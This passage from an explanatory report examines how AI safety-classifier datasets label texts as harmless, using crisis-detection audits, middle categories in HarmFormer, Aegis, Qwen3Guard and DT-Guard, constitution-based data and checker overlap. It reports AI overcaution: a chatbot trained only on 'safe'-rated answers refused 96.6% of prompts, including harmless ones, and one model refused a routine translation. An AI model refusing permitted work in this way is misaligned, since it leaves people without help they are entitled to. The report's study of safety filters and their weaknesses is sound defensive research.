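If all 456 conversations that the classifier flagged were genuine cases, it missed 15% of the genuine cases among those 800 (80 of 536). But the psychologists didn't review those 456, and if any were false alarms, the share missed would be higher. A separate check suggests it could be much higher. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found risk in six, or 1%. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations would contain risk, and the 80 misses would be 40% of them. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six cases.

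Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, which made up for most of the classifier's misses. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. One user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours. The classifier missed the code on its own, but Ash recognised it from the user's earlier explanation and offered help. A label based only on the text of the coded messages would probably also have been "non-suicidal".

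Ash also gave crisis resources in all six of the risk conversations in the random sample. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that at most about 0.5% of all conversations contain a risk that both layers miss. Only about 1% of conversations contained any risk, so Ash could fail in half of those and still be within that limit. The 77 out of 80 result is more reassuring, although it covers only conversations the judge had flagged. The audit measured whether users received crisis resources but did not follow what happened to them afterwards.

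In another test, a detector seemed to react to the wrong details. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health chatbot 14 written descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. A banner with a link to a crisis line appeared for only four of the descriptions. The other ten produced no banner in any of their 160 responses.

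In one case, a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description covered only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood test results. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours either way, so the missing banner didn't mean the chatbot had classified the patient as healthy. Overall, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

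The test used invented patients at a single point in time, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since. The prompts also told the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, which people in distress don't usually do. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this format caused some of the errors in the chatbot's medical advice. That criticism is about the advice, but the format could well affect the banner too, since the detector stopped working when someone added a normal blood test.

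## Dataset designs that record positive evidence of safety

Since 2024, several teams have built datasets in which a harmless text gets its label for a stated reason, not just because nobody marked it as harmful. Some add a third category for texts that are hard to classify. Others write a definition of harmless content and produce examples that fit it, or generate harmless texts that look dangerous and then check them.

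### A third category

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives each web page a separate label for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. A page is "Toxic" if it promotes the harm, "Topical" if it discusses the harm neutrally or to educate, and "Safe" if it has nothing to do with the harm. A news report on suicide prevention would be Topical for self-inflicted harm and Safe for the other four. A filter with only two labels would have to group that report either with unrelated pages, such as recipes, or with pages that promote suicide.

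Two experts labelled 491 pages this way, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The researchers then prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the same scheme. It labelled 3 million pages, and they used about 258,000 of these to train and test their classifier, HarmFormer. GPT-4o therefore assigned nearly all the "Safe" labels. On the experts' pages, it found 79% of the toxic ones overall, but only 61% of those with hate and violence and 57% of those with ideological harm.

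HarmFormer found 81% of the toxic pages in its own test set, but GPT-4o had labelled that set too. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled a toxic page as non-toxic, HarmFormer was scored as correct for making the same mistake. OpenAI's moderation data are a more independent test because people labelled them. On that test, HarmFormer caught 84% of the harmful texts, and its precision of 64% implies that it also flagged about 21% of the harmless ones.

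Many of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent event, the kind of page that the Topical label should keep from being flagged as harmful. GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake when it gave the Topical label to a snippet that repeats, without criticism, a claim that microwave ovens cause DNA changes that can lead to cancer.

Nvidia's Aegis dataset has a middle category, "Needs Caution", which annotators use for ambiguous cases. For *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had 12 people annotate conversations with a chatbot, with at least three judgements for each. The data include 10,085 "Safe" labels and 3,461 "Needs Caution" labels. If someone who wants two classes moves the "Needs Caution" labels into "Safe", doubtful cases will make up about a quarter of that class.

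Ghosh and colleagues trained one moderation model to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe and another to treat it as safe. The first had the higher F1 score on Aegis's own test data (0.85 against 0.76), and the second had the higher score on OpenAI's data (0.77 against 0.68). But the two models ranked texts by risk about equally well when performance was measured across all thresholds, both scoring 0.941 on Aegis and about 0.845 on OpenAI's data. Changing how the doubtful cases were labeled shifted the line between safe and unsafe without making either model better at telling them apart. For the next version of the data, *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) kept the category but trained their models to call each prompt or reply either safe or unsafe, so a model's verdict doesn't show which cases annotators would have doubted.

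### When models decide what is doubtful

Alibaba's Qwen team gets its middle category, "controversial", from disagreement between classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure for a dataset of more than 1.19 million texts:

1. Several Qwen models vote on whether each unlabelled text is safe or unsafe. On a sample that people had labelled, these votes had an F1 score above 0.9.
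2. The team splits the data in half and trains two classifiers on the first half. One gets extra unsafe examples, which makes it strict, and the other gets extra safe examples, which makes it loose.
3. Both classify the second half. Where they disagree, the text becomes "controversial".
4. The halves swap roles, so that every text goes through the same test.
5. The team splits the data again and uses a larger Qwen model to help correct the remaining labels.

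(In one place the report gives the two mixtures in step 2 the other way round, but the team's own experiments found that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive.)

A "controversial" text is therefore one whose label depends on the mix of training examples. People may also disagree about it, but nobody collected their judgments. If both classifiers miss the harm in the courteous message, their labels match and the message stays "safe".

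Users can run the model in a strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On seven sets of English prompts, the largest model has a reported average F1 score of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for the best competing model, PolyGuard. But that average uses whichever mode scored higher on each set. With a single mode used throughout, the average is 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard's. The team also trained a mid-sized version without the "controversial" category. It averages 85.8, compared with 85.6 and 85.1 for the two modes of the version that has the category.

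The third category still helps an operator who knows which policy applies. On ToxicChat, whose annotators were fairly permissive, loose mode raised the mid-sized model's score from 71.1 to 80.9. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples of their own could choose the right mode in advance, although they might get much of the same benefit by adjusting the threshold of an ordinary classifier.

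For *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,918,565 already labeled texts from older safety datasets and had a language model, GLM-5.1, label them all again. If the new label matched the old one, they kept the text without further review. If it didn't, GLM-5.1 judged the text three more times. When all three verdicts supported a change, human experts either confirmed the new label or rejected the text. When the verdicts were split, the text was labeled "Borderline".

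This left 1,121,574 texts. The researchers then balanced the classes, which reduced the set to 450,000 safe, 317,134 unsafe and 44,763 borderline examples. They chose these proportions, so the figures don't show how common borderline texts are.

A second judge's agreement strengthens the evidence that a text is safe, but how much depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. The annotators of the hypothetical news site missed 2,000 toxic comments, 1,600 of them polite. A second judge who catches 80% of toxic comments, regardless of wording, would leave 400 of these in the safe class. A second judge with the annotators' weakness, who catches 95% of open abuse but only 20% of polite abuse, would leave 1,300. GLM-5.1 may be much better than this second judge at recognising polite harm, but the experts never saw the texts on which it agreed with the old label, so their review can't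 show how many harmful texts both missed.

DT-Guard, which Liu and colleagues trained on this data, has an average F1 score of 0.886 on ten sets of prompts, compared with 0.852 for the largest Qwen3Guard model. All seven training variants they compare include the borderline class, so we can't tell how much that class contributed to the score.

The four middle categories sound alike but record different things, and each gives "safe" a different meaning.

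| Dataset | Middle category | Why a text goes there | What "safe" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmFormer | Topical | GPT-4o finds that it discusses a harm without promoting it | GPT-4o finds it unrelated to that harm |
| Aegis | Needs Caution | Annotators find it ambiguous | Annotators find no listed risk |
| Qwen3Guard | Controversial | A strict and a loose classifier disagree | Both classifiers pass it |
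| DT-Guard | Borderline | GLM-5.1 disputes the old label, then gives split verdicts | GLM-5.1 agrees with the old label, or experts confirm a change |

### Writing down what counts as harmless

A middle category removes some doubtful texts from the safe class, but it doesn't define what the safe class should contain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with two written lists, together called a constitution. In its example about chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

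The Anthropic researchers then have a language model write requests covering every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. They use a model that Anthropic hasn't trained to refuse, since most chatbots would decline to write the harmful texts. A second model removes any remaining refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the texts for variety, and add harmless texts collected by outside contractors. They report that listing permitted content is essential for limiting wrongful refusals, and that specifying both permitted and prohibited content helps the classifier learn the boundary between them.

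The label still comes from the instruction that produced the text. If the model writes something dangerous when asked for high-school chemistry, the filter for refusals won't catch it. In this respect the generated texts are presumed negatives, like the GPT-3 examples that made Markov and colleagues' classifier worse. But unlike a random sample of comments that happened to pass, the written list lets an outsider see which harmless topics the negative class covers and point out what is missing.

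*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, applies the method on a much larger scale. Its constitution has 29 policies for harmful content and 17 for ordinary harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each policy for harmful content also describes nearby harmless uses. The entry for arson lists words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", along with the people most likely to use them innocently, such as fire investigators. The dataset has 440,545 harmful texts, 602,769 harmless ones close to a particular policy, and 216,137 ordinary ones.

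Its records also contain more information than most. They list the policy, subcategory, source, generation method, language and any matching harmful text. Readers can learn from these fields how a text entered the dataset and which harm it resembles, but not whether anyone checked it against the other 28 harm policies.

The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven sets of prompts. The company reviewed the misses and attributes most of them to wrong labels in the test sets. The company has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, since the auditors in *CourtGuard* changed at least 7% of "unsafe" labels to "safe".

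### Harmless texts that look dangerous

Near-miss negatives shift a classifier's decision boundary the most, but they are also the hardest negatives to certify as safe. The Qwen team pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. Nobody needs to check the cake question, but it shares only a few everyday words with the bomb question. HaloGuard's pairs keep the topic and change the purpose, so a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise arson. An answer to the second question could help an arsonist avoid leaving traces, and a badly written version of the question could amount to a request for that help.

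HaloGuard's pipeline therefore includes a model that compares each text with its policy and rewrites any that drift from it. The model skips texts in ciphers or other encodings because it can't decode them. Another filter detects refusals. The company added it after a model refused to translate a text into Swahili and the refusal ended up in the dataset, labeled as harmless.

FakeHarm, a set that *Safety for Whom?* introduced in September 2026, is a simpler case. It covers 18 types of prompt that sound harmful but aren't, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent verbs aimed at harmless targets, and questions about historical atrocities. A language model wrote 12,175 prompts, and two checks followed:

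- WildGuard, the moderation model, judged whether each prompt was harmful. The researchers removed the 157 that it flagged.
- Qwen3-8B, the chatbot they planned to train, answered the rest. They removed another 63 prompts because WildGuard did not confirm that the chatbot had complied.

This left 11,955 prompts, or 98% of the original set. Three of the types (double meanings, figures of speech and harmless targets) make up 62% of the prompts, while the eleven smallest together make up 8%. Training a chatbot on this data would expose it to 3,302 prompts with double meanings but only 95 about historical events.

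As a side effect, the second check also removed any request that the chatbot refused, which works against FakeHarm's purpose of teaching a chatbot not to refuse harmless requests. This removed at most 63 prompts, so the effect is small here, but it would be larger with a chatbot that refused more often.

Adding FakeHarm to training data made up only of refusals reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest. The effect on responses to harmful requests is unclear, because unsafe answers became less common according to the main text but rose from near zero according to a figure caption.

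People can write and check near-miss negatives by hand if the set is small. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, with a written boundary between harmful and harmless for each of six harms. In one pair, the harmful prompt spreads a popular myth that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic, and the harmless prompt debunks it.

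Their results also show why it matters which model checks the data. Breeze Guard, a model they trained for Taiwan, had an F1 score 0.17 higher than Granite Guardian, IBM's general moderation model, and for scams the gap was 0.66. They also built the test, which may have widened the gap. Even so, if Granite Guardian had found no scams in a set of Taiwanese messages, that would have been very weak evidence that the set contained none.

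### When one model writes, checks and grades

The FakeHarm experiments used WildGuard to identify harmless prompts and compliant answers, and later to measure how often the trained chatbot refused. If WildGuard misses some kind of harm, prompts with that harm stay in the set as harmless. If it misclassifies cautious answers as refusals, the error affects both the training data and the refusal score. The researchers used a different model, Llama Guard 3, to detect unsafe answers, so that part of the evaluation is more independent.

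Aegis2.0 has a similar overlap. Annotators judged whole conversations, and when they found one unsafe, a jury of three language models decided whether the chatbot's reply was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury for its agreement with WildGuard, so it probably makes some of the same mistakes. One juror was a version of Gemma 2, the model that wrote the dataset's 5,200 artificial refusals. The other two came from Mistral AI, which also made the smaller model that wrote the rest of the replies. Models from the same company don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but jurors from three unrelated companies would have been a stronger check.

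One partial remedy is to test whether a false assumption misleads the checker. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) wanted to mark the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions always contained a false assumption. They kept the marked words only if the model accepted the correct assumption and rejected the false one.

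This removes answers in which a model merely agrees with the question. It doesn't reveal harms that the model can't detect. The researchers also took the correct answer from the dataset's existing label, so if that label is wrong and GPT-4o-mini rejects it, the prompt loses its marked words but keeps the wrong label. A dataset builder could make better use of such cases by sending them to a person.

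People who know the harm can find shared mistakes directly by reading a random sample of the certified texts. If they find no harmful prompts among 300 sampled from FakeHarm, then probably at most about 1% of the set is harmful in a way they would notice.

### What certification costs

Having two people read each of HaloGuard's 602,769 near-miss texts would cost about $36,000 for a single harm and about $540,000 for 15 harms, at the three cents per judgement that DiPietro and colleagues paid. This is a strong argument for letting models do most of the checking and having people review samples and disputed cases, as Liu and colleagues did.

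Strict checking also discards data. DT-Guard's first round removed 796,991 texts, or 42% of the total. Under the published rules, a text was removed only if experts rejected GLM-5.1's new label for it. Experts are unlikely to have read and rejected nearly 800,000 texts, so other filters probably removed many of them. Unusual or ambiguous texts are the most likely to fail a check, and they may be more useful for training a classifier than additional ordinary texts such as recipes.

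An overly cautious filter can do more damage than a few wrong labels. In one experiment, the Qwen team trained a chatbot by rewarding only answers that Qwen3Guard rated "safe", not those it rated "controversial" or "unsafe". The share of answers that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the chatbot refused at least 134 harmless prompts. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3% and 86.5% of answers were judged safe.

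*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that prompts written by language models tend to be grammatical, explicit and unlike what people type, so a classifier may learn to recognise the style instead of the harm. To avoid this, the company based its prompts on real ones from sets such as ToxicChat and had a model rewrite some of them to sound more human. The company treated harmful and harmless prompts the same way so that style would not reveal the label.

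Translation caused a related problem. An early version of the dataset included translations of only the harmful texts, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The company fixed this by also translating the matching harmless texts, which meant there were more texts to check.

### A record for one text

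None of these datasets records everything a later user would need, but the necessary fields would fit in a small table. The invented record below is for the news report on suicide prevention, which a developer wants to use as a near-miss negative for a classifier that detects encouragement of self-harm. The label applies only to the headline and article, not to the photograph or the readers' comments.

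| Harm | Policy version | Checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or instructing self-harm | Self-harm policy 2.1, March 2026 | Two trained annotators, separately | Not found (2 of 2) |
| Depicting self-harm | Self-harm policy 2.1, March 2026 | Two trained annotators, separately | Not found (1 of 2), settled by a third |
| Insults and abuse | Toxicity policy 1.4, June 2025 | Classifier only, score 0.03 | Presumed absent |
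| False medical claims | None | Nobody | Not assessed |
| Privacy violations | None | Nobody | Not assessed |
| Risk to the writer | None | Nobody | Not assessed |

The developer needs the first row, which makes the article a checked negative for that classifier. The second row records a disagreement that a single label would hide. Someone building a toxicity classifier could use the article as a presumed negative, but someone building a detector for bad medical advice should leave it out or have it checked first. If the self-harm policy changes to forbid naming a method, only the first two rows need to be rechecked.

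Software that loads the file must keep the "not assessed" entries and not turn them into zeros.

### Safe for which use?

One objection to these designs is that no text is safe for every use, so checking cannot justify the label. The prevention report may suit a newspaper but distress a reader who has just lost a brother. Mendu and colleagues point out that a page recommending head massages could offend people in cultures that consider the head sacred. *Safety for Whom?* describes the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth".

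The objection is right about the word "safe" when it is unqualified, but the record makes a narrower claim, that certain people looked for certain harms under a certain policy and did not find them. That claim can be true even if the article upsets someone, and it is enough to decide whether the article belongs in a particular training set. People accept similar limits in other useful checks, such as an electrician's certificate that covers a house's wiring but not its roof.

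Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) makes a similarly worded claim about a video generator that uses an Aegis model to block prompts in eleven categories, such as violence and harassment. Any other prompt counts as safe "from the prompt-filtering standpoint". Privacy is one of Aegis's categories but isn't among the eleven, so a request that exposes someone's home address could pass this filter. The wording is still accurate because it covers only the prompt filter, and readers can infer that they should look for other safeguards.

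Developers often want a single column to train on, but if someone copies a verdict without its stated scope, later users can't see what the verdict covers. Software can instead fill in the column from the record for one named use. A text would get "yes" if a checker had looked for every harm on that use's list under the current policy and found none, "no" if a checker had found any of them, and a blank otherwise.
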